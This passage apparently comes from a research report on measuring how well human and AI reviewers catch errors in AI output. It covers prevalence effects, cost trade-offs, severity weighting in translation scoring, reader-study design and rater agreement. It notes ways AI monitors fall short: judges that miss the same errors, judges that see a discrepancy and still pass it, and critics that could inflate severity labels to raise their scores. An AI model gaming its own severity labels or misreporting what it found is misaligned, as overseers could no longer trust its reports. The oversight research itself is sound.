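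The screeners' median time on a correctly cleared bag rose from 5.9 to 9.5 seconds. Eye tracking showed that they looked directly at the threats about as often under both instructions, so they seem to have caught more by judging what they saw more strictly rather than by searching more of the bag.

The average *d'* fell from 2.25 to 2.01, which would normally suggest that stricter screeners had become worse at recognising threats. Sterchi and colleagues think the formula is at fault. It assumes that suspicion varies equally for harmless and dangerous bags, but some threats are obvious and others are very hard to see, so suspicion probably varies more for dangerous bags. They prefer

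*d*ₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [z(hit rate) − *s* × z(false-alarm rate)],

where *s* is the spread of suspicion for harmless bags divided by the spread for dangerous ones. With *s* set to 0.6, as earlier studies had suggested, sensitivity was almost unchanged at 2.03 and 2.08. Errors in AI output also range from obvious to nearly invisible. Developers who report *d'* should therefore report the hit rate and false-alarm rate too, so that readers can check whether the conclusion depends on the formula.

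### Rare targets mostly shift the criterion

In the group that couldn't correct its answers, Fleck and Mitroff found a false-alarm rate of 0.70% when half of the pictures contained a tool and 0.06% when 2% did. The average rates give a *d'* of about 3.7 in both cases, even though the miss rate tripled. Each false-alarm rate comes from only six or seven false alarms, so the close match in *d'* is partly luck.

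*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with much more evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The size of the criterion shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons they wanted. However, the shift is large enough that its direction is hardly in doubt.

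The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count borderline cases as belonging to a category as it becomes rarer. An overseer who rarely learns whether an AI answer was wrong might therefore become less likely to miss borderline errors as errors become rarer, but more likely to raise false alarms. We can't tell from the airport results which way AI reviewers would shift.

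Professional screeners also do worse when threats are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which Wolfe and colleagues gave airport screeners five sets of bags, with threats rare in all but the fourth. Screeners did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth, although practice may have helped by then. Sterchi and colleagues note that this study, unlike most, found a lower *d'* when threats were rare. Professional screeners may therefore become less able to recognise rare threats, as well as less willing to report them.

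Some types of target can be rare even when targets in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a game in which players check bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. A code reviewer who finds a style problem in every file might similarly overlook a security hole that appears once a month.

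### What a miss costs

*d'* can't tell a developer whether reviewer A or reviewer B is the better one to employ. That depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the prevalence of errors, then

expected cost per item = *p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss cost *M* units.

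- Reviewer A costs 0.05 × 0.10 × *M* + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.005*M* + 0.19.
- Reviewer B costs 0.05 × 0.30 × *M* + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.015*M* + 0.0475.

A is cheaper when 0.01*M* is more than 0.1425, so a miss has to cost more than about 14 false alarms. In 1,000 answers, A catches ten more errors than B but raises about 142 more false alarms. The break-even point depends heavily on prevalence:

| Share of answers that are wrong | A is better if a miss costs more than |
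|---|---|
| 1% | 74 false alarms |
| 5% | 14 false alarms |
| 20% | 3 false alarms |
| 50% | 0.75 false alarms |

At an airport, a false alarm usually leads to a few minutes of searching a bag, while a miss could let a bomb onto an aircraft, so A is clearly better. B is probably better for someone checking an AI's spelling. If errors differ in severity, *M* also needs severity weights.

By the same reasoning, flagging less when errors are rare can be right. As with the comments of OpenAI's code reviewer, a flag is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to be right. Here that chance must be above 1 ÷ (1 + *M*), which is 5% if a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms. A slightly odd answer is less likely to be wrong if it comes from a very reliable model, so a sensible overseer will let more such answers pass.

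The shift is dangerous when a miss would do so much harm that people should keep flagging anyway. Fleck and Mitroff told participants that it was imperative not to miss a tool and warned them not to start answering "no" automatically. Without the correction key, people still missed the rarest tools at three times the rate of the common ones.

### Testing reviewers when half the items are wrong

Developers often test reviewers on sets in which about half of the items are wrong, because this produces plenty of errors to count. Such a test inflates precision and, because of the prevalence effect, may also overstate the catch rate. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 10% of tools when tools appeared half the time, but 31% when tools were rare and they had no correction key.

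Balanced accuracy doesn't solve this, because it is independent of prevalence only if prevalence doesn't change how people behave. These participants' balanced accuracy fell from about 95% to 84%, although their *d'* stayed the same.

A half-and-half test can also lead a developer to choose the wrong reviewer, even if nobody changes their behaviour. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, reviewer A's errors on the test are equivalent to 0.60 false alarms per item and reviewer B's to 1.53, so A looks much better. At a prevalence of 5%, the figures are 0.24 for A and 0.20 for B, so B is better. Developers can correct for this by using the real prevalence in the calculation, but they can't calculate how people's behaviour will change when errors become rarer.

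Comparisons between people with and without an AI assistant are safer, since both groups see the same number of errors. But the assistant may affect how common people think errors are. An assistant that flags most answers could make reviewers more suspicious, and one that usually approves could make them less so. The size of the benefit may therefore differ in ordinary use. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AI was wrong about a third of the time. If people become more willing to accept answers as the AI improves, they may correct an even smaller share of its errors than the study suggests.

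The alternative is to plant errors in ordinary work at a low rate, as airports do, but measurement is then slow. About 62 planted errors are enough to measure a catch rate near 80% to within ten percentage points. If one answer in 50 contains a planted error, collecting 62 takes 3,100 reviews. If 2% of ordinary answers are also wrong, planting at this rate roughly doubles the number of errors that reviewers see. This may make them more alert, so the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without planted errors.

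### Evidence from people who check AI output

Tests with planted errors suggest that people miss many AI mistakes even when they are checking for them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a *d'* of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Neither result shows whether people missed errors because they were rare, since that requires comparing the same task at different error rates.

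*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) did make that comparison, but with people labelling images to train AI, not checking an AI's answers. As targets became rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Combining several people's answers usually reduced both kinds of mistake but didn't remove the prevalence effect. In one experiment, where 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and taking a vote increased the misses. If each person independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote of three people will miss about 57%. A developer who relies on majority votes to catch rare errors should therefore first check that individual reviewers catch more than half of them.

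AI reviewers may also adjust to how common errors are. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked AI-written drafts of company accounts and was told how often the drafts contained errors. It checked more when errors were more common. At a 5% error rate, the expected loss was 27 minutes from checking everything and 30 minutes from checking nothing, and the model checked every line in 54% of cases. The paper notes that this is not direct evidence about people.

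The heart-recording study by Schlicker and colleagues varied how often an AI was wrong while people used it, but the error rate rose over time and the recordings in the last block were unusual. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to review output with 2%, 10% or 50% errors, draw every group's wrong answers from the same pool, and give no feedback. Comparing catch rates and false-alarm rates across the groups would show how far results from a test with 50% errors apply to ordinary work.

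## Translation quality scoring: weighting errors by severity

People who evaluate machine translation have long used severity weights, so that a serious error counts for more than a small one.

### Marking errors and adding them up

The best-known method for scoring translation quality is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which European research projects developed between 2012 and 2018. A professional translator compares a translation with its source, highlights each error, and gives it a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Each severity has a weight, and the translation's score is the sum of its errors' weights, so lower scores are better.

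Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a Google study, used these weights:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| A segment too garbled to separate into individual errors | 25 |
| Major: may confuse or mislead the reader | 5 |
| Minor: noticeable, but doesn't mislead | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral: a matter of taste | 0 |

A segment (one or more sentences) that contains a major mistranslation (5 points), two awkward phrases (1 point each) and the wrong style of quotation mark (0.1 points) has a penalty of 7.1. Leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" would be a major error because it changes the meaning. Translators mark only the five worst errors in a segment, so the highest possible penalty is 25.

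Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was under each. They chose 5 because it best balanced the ranking's stability with its ability to tell the systems apart. They didn't base it on any measurement of how much errors harm readers. The general MQM standard recommends 1 for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because what counts as critical often depends on how people will use the text. Their weight of 5 may therefore suit a ranking of news translations, but there is little reason to expect it to suit a review of prescriptions or code.

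### Professional translators and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a large yearly comparison of translation systems. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked errors in ten translations of the same news texts, two or three of which were by people. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals also gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6. The table shows where the human translations ranked.

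| Human translation | WMT's own raters | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but WMT's raters ranked two of the human translations last. Those raters were crowd workers for Chinese to English and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. One of the two translations was a deliberately free paraphrase, and Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

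In 2018 Hassan and colleagues claimed that machines matched human translators on Chinese news. Freitag and colleagues didn't retest that system, but their results show that inexperienced raters can score machines and people as equal when experts see a clear difference. Professionals ranked the systems almost the same way with the simple 0–6 scale as with MQM, so most of the change came from who did the rating rather than from MQM's weights, though MQM separated the systems more clearly.

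The study reports separate penalties for major and minor errors, so readers can check whether weighting major errors at 5 affected the rankings. In English to German, every human translation had lower penalties of both kinds than every machine translation, so no weight could put a machine ahead. In Chinese to English, human translation B had the most minor errors of all ten versions, but it had enough fewer major errors than the machines to beat them all even if both kinds counted equally. The order of the machines depends more on the weight. Two English-to-German systems, eTranslation and Tencent, scored 2.33 and 2.35, and would swap places at a major-error weight of roughly 10, which is the weight the MQM standard recommends.

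### Do machines match human translators now?

Machine translation has improved since 2020, and results now often depend on who rates the translations and how they score errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators re-annotate eight English-to-Russian versions of texts from WMT's 2024 evaluation. WMT's annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and found an average of 0.65 errors, while the professionals spent over six minutes and found 4.66.

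When Popov and colleagues converted the professionals' marks into MQM scores, the human translation came third, behind two AI systems. When they averaged the same professionals' ratings for accuracy and fluency, the human translation effectively tied for first, scoring 83.94 to the runner-up's 83.87.

For most languages, WMT now uses a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark major and minor errors, then score the segment from 0 to 100. Errors have no fixed weights, so each annotator decides how much a major error matters. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. These were both of the pairs scored with MQM, but only four of the 13 scored with ESA. This doesn't show that the scoring method caused the difference, because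 only two pairs used MQM and the languages and annotators also differed.

WMT (2026) switched to a version of ESA that shows annotators several translations side by side. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results for 16 language pairs and 44 systems. Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first. Machine translations that people had edited ranked eighth when the paper averaged scores over segments, but second when it averaged within each document first. A spoken document is a single segment, while a software document can have up to 37, so averaging by document gives speech much more influence. Choosing what to average is therefore another way of weighting errors. The overall ranks are rough, because human translations were available for only six of the 16 pairs.

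### Scoring critics by severity

The same method can score critics, with points for the errors they find in place of penalties for the errors they make. Suppose a program contains 2 major and 10 minor errors. Critic A finds 1 major and 8 minor errors, and critic B finds 2 major and 4 minor ones. If a major error has weight *w* and a minor one has weight 1, then

weighted catch rate = (*w* × major errors found + minor errors found) ÷ (*w* × all major errors + all minor errors).

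| Weight of a major error | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain count) | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 65% | 70% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |
| 100 | 51% | 97% |

Critic A finds four more minor errors than critic B, and B finds one more major error than A, so B scores higher only if a major error counts for more than four minor ones. A developer who picks the weight after seeing the results can make either critic win, because weights of 3 and 5 would both seem reasonable to readers. Developers should therefore state the weights before the test, then check a range of other weights. They should also report the weight at which the ranking changes, since this is more informative than a single score such as 70%.

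A higher weight for major errors also makes the score noisier, because the result depends on fewer errors. Statisticians estimate the effective number of equally weighted errors as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 12 errors here count as 12 at a weight of 1, about 6.7 at a weight of 5, and 4.3 at a weight of 10. A test that gives major errors a high weight therefore needs many of them.

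Like a plain catch rate, the weighted one needs a false-alarm rate beside it.

### People disagree about severity

The labels "major" and "minor" are people's opinions, but the calculation treats them as facts. If an expert changes just one error that only A found from minor to major, the result at a weight of 5 reverses, and A leads by 71% to 58%.

Annotators often disagree about translation errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared how people marked the same translations and found that they agreed less on minor errors than on major ones. Even the passages they marked overlapped with an F1 of at most 0.51. A researcher who inspected WMT's 2025 annotations of Serbian translations found that annotators had missed some nonexistent words and marked some entirely correct passages as errors.

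A two-level scale can also turn a small disagreement about severity into a large difference in score. Popov and colleagues used five levels of severity because many errors fall between minor and major. To calculate MQM scores, they counted levels 2 and 3 as minor and levels 4 and 5 as major. If one translator rates an error 3 and another rates it 4, the error gets a weight of 1 from the first and 5 from the second. If the severity levels themselves were the weights, it would get 3 and 4. Having more levels makes the jump smaller but also gives people more chances to disagree.

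Raters also differ in how strict they are overall. Among Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English raters, the strictest gave an average penalty of 6.27, which was 79% higher than the most lenient rater's 3.50. The worst machine's penalty was only 71% higher than the best human translation's. Some of the gap between raters may come from the documents they were given. Each rater marked all ten versions of a document, so strictness affected all the versions alike. If one person had marked the human translations and another the machine ones, the ranking could have been wrong.

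A 0–100 scale has this problem too. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score English-to-Japanese translations, some of them twice. In the larger of their two experiments, two people's scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, depending on how many versions they saw at once. The same person's two scores differed by 8 to 14 points. Developers should therefore have the same people judge every critic. Medical researchers have developed statistics for the differences that remain.

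### Many small finds can hide a serious miss

Adding up weights lets a critic make up for missing a major error by finding enough minor ones. If critic A also found the last two minor errors, it would score 75% at a weight of 5 and beat B's 70%, even though it missed half of the major errors. That may be acceptable in a news translation, but if the major error lets an attacker into a bank's servers, no number of corrected variable names makes up for missing it. Raising the weight of major errors only increases the number of minor errors a critic must find to compensate.

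One alternative is to report a separate catch rate for each severity level. A finds 50% of major errors and 80% of minor ones, and B finds 100% and 40%. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of AI translation evaluators, reports results for severe errors separately. Measured against its reference annotations, human annotation found fewer than half of all errors but 65% of the severe ones. A single rate would have hidden this difference. Separate rates often don't show which is better overall, but they let readers apply their own priorities.

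A developer who needs to choose one critic can instead set a limit on severe misses, such as 5%, and compare the critics that meet it on minor errors and false alarms. This avoids having to decide how many typos count as much as one security hole. But it takes a lot of data, because even a critic that misses nothing must be tested on 59 severe errors to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. The limit also depends on the severity labels, so a developer could meet it by relabelling missed severe errors as minor.

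### Critics can exaggerate

If a critic's own severity labels count towards its score, it can gain points by calling every error major. Critic B could relabel the four minor errors it found as major and raise its score from 14 points to 30, even though the maximum is supposed to be 20. Experts should therefore set the severity labels before seeing any critique.

*Beyond Prompts* gives an AI evaluator credit for finding a severe error whatever severity it assigns, and separately measures its precision, the share of errors it called severe that really were. Developers need to know this precision because exaggerated severity can mislead the overseer even if it doesn't affect the evaluator's catch rate. Someone who reads that a harmless line is a "critical vulnerability" may reject good work or, after enough false warnings, ignore a real one. Exaggeration can also defeat a rule like the one Trębacz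 and colleagues described for OpenAI's code reviewer, which allows less certain comments when the possible bug is more serious.

AI models may overstate severity even when they have no incentive to. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge and clinicians rate the potential harm of medical AI systems' decisions. The AI judge rated 50.0% of the decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. The clinicians gave a lower severity rating to 71% of the decisions that the AI judge rated severely harmful.

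The clinicians' ratings are an uncertain standard. When ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16). Chen and colleagues therefore had three annotators rate each decision in the main study and sent large disagreements to senior physicians. The resulting standard is usable, but another group of physicians might judge severity differently.

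### Corrections can introduce new harm

A critic's score usually counts only the errors it finds, but acting on a critique can create new errors. Chen and colleagues tested this by replaying patients' records in stages. At each stage, an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatment or discharge. The researchers stopped at its first serious error and continued the same case in different ways. In one version, they told the system only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, they told it what was wrong, what the right action was and why.

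Clinicians rated the results for 150 such errors:

| Share of cases | Bare rejection | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| The system fixed the original error at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The explained correction was about three times as good when judged only by the errors it fixed. But only 39.6% of cases with an explained correction ended in what the researchers called a safe recovery, where the system fixed the error, made a defensible decision and caused no new potentially unsafe problem within two stages. In another 21.4%, the system fixed the original error but then made a new potentially unsafe decision.

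Some new problems would have appeared anyway, so the comparison with bare rejection matters more than the 30.2%. Per 100 errors, the explained correction fixed 48.8 more than bare rejection did and led to new problems in 10.5 more cases. It is therefore better unless a new problem counts for more than about 4.6 of the original errors. Given the margins of error, that break-even point could be as low as 2 or as high as 30. Severity also affects the comparison, because every new problem the study counted carried moderate or severe potential harm, while some of the original errors were clinically unacceptable but not dangerous.

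A score for a critic that people or AI systems act on should therefore be

net benefit = total severity of the errors fixed − total severity of the errors introduced.

Calculating it requires rechecking the whole output after the correction, because the new problems in this study were unrelated to the original error. The corrections were rarely at fault. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it outdated. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after an explained correction and 13% after a bare rejection.

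The AI systems were acting on old records, and the clinicians rated potential harm, not what happened to patients. A doctor might notice sooner that a correction no longer applied. But Kanojia and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked GPT-5.5 to improve translations that were mostly good already. The model rewrote 99.5% of the documents when given quality scores, and 99.9% when suspected errors were also marked. A measure of how much key content the translations preserved fell slightly, from 0.863 to 0.839 with scores alone and 0.834 with both. When the researchers warned the model in a new prompt that the scores and marks could be wrong, and told it to change only errors it had confirmed, the measure rose to 0.911.

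## Medical image reading: separating real gains from differences between readers

Radiologists disagree about the same scan, so a company that wants to show that its software helps them must rule out that the improvement came from the particular radiologists or scans it tested. Medical researchers have a standard method for this, the multi-reader multi-case study.

### The same people and the same scans, with and without the tool

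In the usual study, several radiologists, called readers, each read every case twice, once with the tool and once without. A typical study has 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 patients with the disease and about as many without it, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends such studies to companies whose software marks possible abnormalities on scans. According to the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), at least four weeks should pass between two readings of the same case, so that readers don't remember it. Someone who has found a bug in a program may remember it for much longer, so developers can instead have each reviewer check half of the items with help and the other half without, and swap the halves for other reviewers.

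Readers usually rate how suspicious each scan looks, and researchers use the ratings to calculate the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a reader rates a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. The AUC doesn't depend on how suspicious a scan must look before a reader flags it, so a tool can't raise it just by making people flag more scans. But patient care depends on decisions rather than ratings, so the FDA recommends reporting the catch rate and false alarms at the point where readers would act. These measures can show a different result from the AUC. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI help raised the AUC modestly and made reading faster, but didn't significantly change diagnostic accuracy.

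### Why both readers and cases count as samples

A hospital wants to know whether a tool will help its own radiologists with its own patients, so the radiologists and scans in a study are useful to it only as samples of larger populations. Testing five radiologists on thousands of scans gives a precise answer about those five but not about radiologists in general. A study with only ten scans has the same limitation for scans, even if hundreds of radiologists read them.

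Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how much differences between readers can affect the size of study needed. They start from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. The average AUC was 0.941 with one kind and 0.897 with the other, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.088. They calculate that a new study with five readers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, would need 126 cases if its conclusion applied only to those five, but 213 if it applied to other radiologists too. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

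Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. Researchers who can't find that many can still draw conclusions about the readers they tested, as long as they state that the conclusions apply only to those readers.

Readers differ in how much a tool helps them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested 140 radiologists on chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. They measured how far each radiologist's estimated probability of disease was from the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. After adjusting for noise in the individual results, they found that the half of the radiologists who benefited more improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by an average of 0.36. Years of experience, specialisation in chest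 imaging and familiarity with AI tools didn't predict who would benefit.

When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided skill and their improvement with AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. But a radiologist who does badly by chance without AI looks weak, and can then appear to improve with AI even if it doesn't help. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the overall link between them was no longer significant. A developer's finding that an assistant "helps the weakest reviewers most" could come from the same mistake if both measurements used the same cases.

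### How precisely a study can measure the gain

Suppose a study measures accuracy, and the same readers review the same cases with and without a tool. A good reader is good in both conditions, and a hard case is hard in both, so these differences cancel when the researchers subtract one score from the other. *Sample size estimation for ROC studies OR method* makes this point about reader variance, the spread in readers' general ability. What remains is that the tool helps some readers more than others, that it helps with some cases more than others, and that there is some leftover noise in each judgement. Approximately,

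variance of the measured gain = 2 × (tool-by-reader variance ÷ readers + tool-by-case variance ÷ cases + residual variance ÷ (readers × cases)).

The formula has a factor of 2 because the gain is the difference between two scores, each with its own variation. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured gain. The AUC needs a longer formula because it compares diseased cases with healthy ones. Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, splits the AUC's variance into seven parts but still divides each part by the number of readers, cases or combinations it comes from.

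Adding cases shrinks only the second and third terms. Suppose the tool-by-reader standard deviation is 4 percentage points, so the variance is 16. With five readers, the first term is 2 × 16 ÷ 5 = 6.4, so the standard error can't fall below √6.4, or about 2.5 points, however many cases the researchers add. With 20 readers, the floor is about 1.3 points. The table also assumes standard deviations of 10 points for tool-by-case differences and 30 for the residual.

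| Readers | Cases | Judgements in each condition | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.6 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1.5 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.3 |

Twenty readers with 100 cases give a more precise answer than five readers with any number of cases. With five readers, a true gain of 5 points would be hard to tell from zero.

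A tool-by-reader standard deviation of 4 points may be high for radiologists. Hillis and Schartz show that the tool-by-reader variance is half the variance of readers' true gains, so the standard deviation of those gains would be about 5.7 points. If the average gain were 5 points, roughly one reader in five would do worse with the tool. The middle 95% of readers would span about 22 points, whereas Hillis and Schartz's planning table stops at 15. People who check AI output have more varied training than radiologists, so their gains might vary more, but a developer would need a pilot study to find out.

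If different people work in each condition, as in the study of law students by Worledge and colleagues, differences in general ability no longer cancel out. In the MRI example, a study needs 8 readers and 134 cases if the same readers work in both conditions, but 20 readers, 10 in each group, and 135 cases if the groups are separate.

### Counting every judgement as independent

Five readers who each review 400 cases produce 2,000 judgements in each condition. Treating these judgements as independent, with accuracy around 80%, gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 2,000), or about 1.3 points, and a 95% interval of ±2.5. But under the assumptions in the table, the standard error is 2.8 and the interval is at least ±5.5. The interval is closer to ±7 after allowing for the difficulty of estimating the spread among readers from only five people.

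If the tool had no effect on average, the narrow interval would still exclude zero about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. It would also be as wide for a study of 20 readers with 100 cases, although that study is more precise.

Psychologists face the same problem when they test people on a set of words or pictures. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* warns that the traditional analysis, which treats only the people as a sample, can produce serious bias. One remedy is to repeatedly redraw both readers and cases at random from the data and see how much the measured gain varies. Redrawing only the individual judgements would miss most of the variation between readers.

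### Raters can agree and be wrong

Researchers often report how well raters agree, because this needs no reference answers. Cohen's kappa compares two raters who sort items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha, which OpenAI used for its contractors' ratings of critiques, extends the idea to any number of raters, to numerical scales and to data with missing ratings. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. *ICC under the Random Factorial Design* defines its simplest form as

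intraclass correlation = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + error variance).

These statistics show whether another rater would probably have given a similar verdict. RSNA, a North American society of radiologists, warns in its teaching slides that "agreement does not imply accuracy or truth". Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, 10 of them obviously and 10 subtly. Two pairs of raters review them:

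| | Agreement | Kappa | Each rater's catch rate | Each rater's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A: both flag only the obvious errors | 100% | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |
| Pair B: each makes mistakes independently | 79% | 0.43 | 80% | 10% |

The raters in pair A agree perfectly but miss half of the errors. Pair B would look unreliable in a report that gave only kappa, but adding a similar third rater and taking a vote would raise its catch rate to about 90% and cut its false-alarm rate to about 3%. Adding a similar third rater to pair A would change neither rate.

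Low agreement between raters limits how accurate they can be. When two raters give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so if they agree on 79% of items, their average accuracy can't be above about 90%. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both raters can give the same wrong verdict.

The intraclass correlation also depends on which items people rate. If the variance between items is 100 and the error variance is 50, the correlation is 0.67. If the items are more similar and their variance is 25, the correlation falls to 0.33, although the raters are just as consistent. Developers therefore shouldn't compare agreement statistics from different sets of items as if they measured the raters alone.

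### Six AI judges that miss the same errors

Pooling several AI judges has the same problem as pair A. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with patients' electronic health records. Each faulty record was a copy of a correct one with a single error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six AI models judged the records, and each model's score was the share of faulty records it flagged minus the share of correct records it flagged. With the full records, the judges averaged 0.75 and the best scored 0.81. All six together scored about 0.85, a small gain that Ghafouri explains by noting that "their errors largely overlap".

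The judges' catch rates ranged from 71% to 96%. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of at least four of the six would have caught about 95% of the errors. The majority vote actually caught 87%, compared with 84% for the average judge. Asking the same judge again would have helped even less, because repeated verdicts agreed 93.4% of the time.

Voting lowered the detection rate for the hardest type of error, in which the agent misreported a value from the patient's record, from 49% for the average judge to 35% for the majority. Voting also loses errors that individual judges usually miss, as it did with rare targets in images, so this drop isn't evidence of overlap. Some judges also noticed the discrepancy without acting on it. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts Ghafouri looked at, the judge acknowledged in the explanation that the reported value contradicted the record.

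A common formula shows how quickly overlap uses up the benefit of more raters. If the errors of *n* raters have an average correlation of *r*, their average score is as precise as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.5, six raters are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number are worth only 2. The same thing can happen to people, as it probably did to Shi and colleagues' committees of three when all the members had seen similar AI suggestions.

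Adding a different kind of check helped much more than adding judges. Ghafouri's rule-based program caught 71% of the errors alone and 97% when combined with the majority of judges. It caught 70% of the misreported values but none of the wrong medical codes, which the judges nearly always noticed. The test could not measure how many false alarms the program would add, because Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct records, so it could not have flagged any of them.

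### More items or more raters?

A developer who can pay for a fixed number of ratings must choose between rating many items a few times each and rating fewer items many times each. Recent studies conflict on which is better.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that a comparison between two AI models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings of each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues also accounted for the same person usually rating many items. They simulated comparisons using real ratings, including safety ratings from 123 people who each rated the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each item and 0.045 when they kept track of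 raters across items. For social media comments rated in batches of 20, keeping raters together within each batch raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

The best number of ratings per item was 40 to 100 for the conversations, depending on the measure, but one for accuracy on the comments.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for a different goal, predicting how a panel of people would label many items. Spreading the budget over more items worked better in all 15 budget settings tested, and significantly better in 14. On one dataset, the second additional label for an item reduced prediction error by less than half as much as the first.

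Part of the conflict comes from what each study treats as the right answer. Where the reference answer is itself a summary of people's opinions, as with offensive comments, more ratings per item make that reference more reliable. Where tests or experts have already settled the answer, and the developer wants to know whether a tool helps reviewers, the variance formula gives clearer guidance. Here are three ways to use 2,000 judgements in each condition, under the same assumptions as before:

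| Design | Reference answers needed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 readers, all reviewing the same 400 cases | 400 | 2.8 |
| 20 readers, all reviewing the same 100 cases | 100 | 2.1 |
| 20 readers, each reviewing a different 100 cases | 2,000 | 1.6 |

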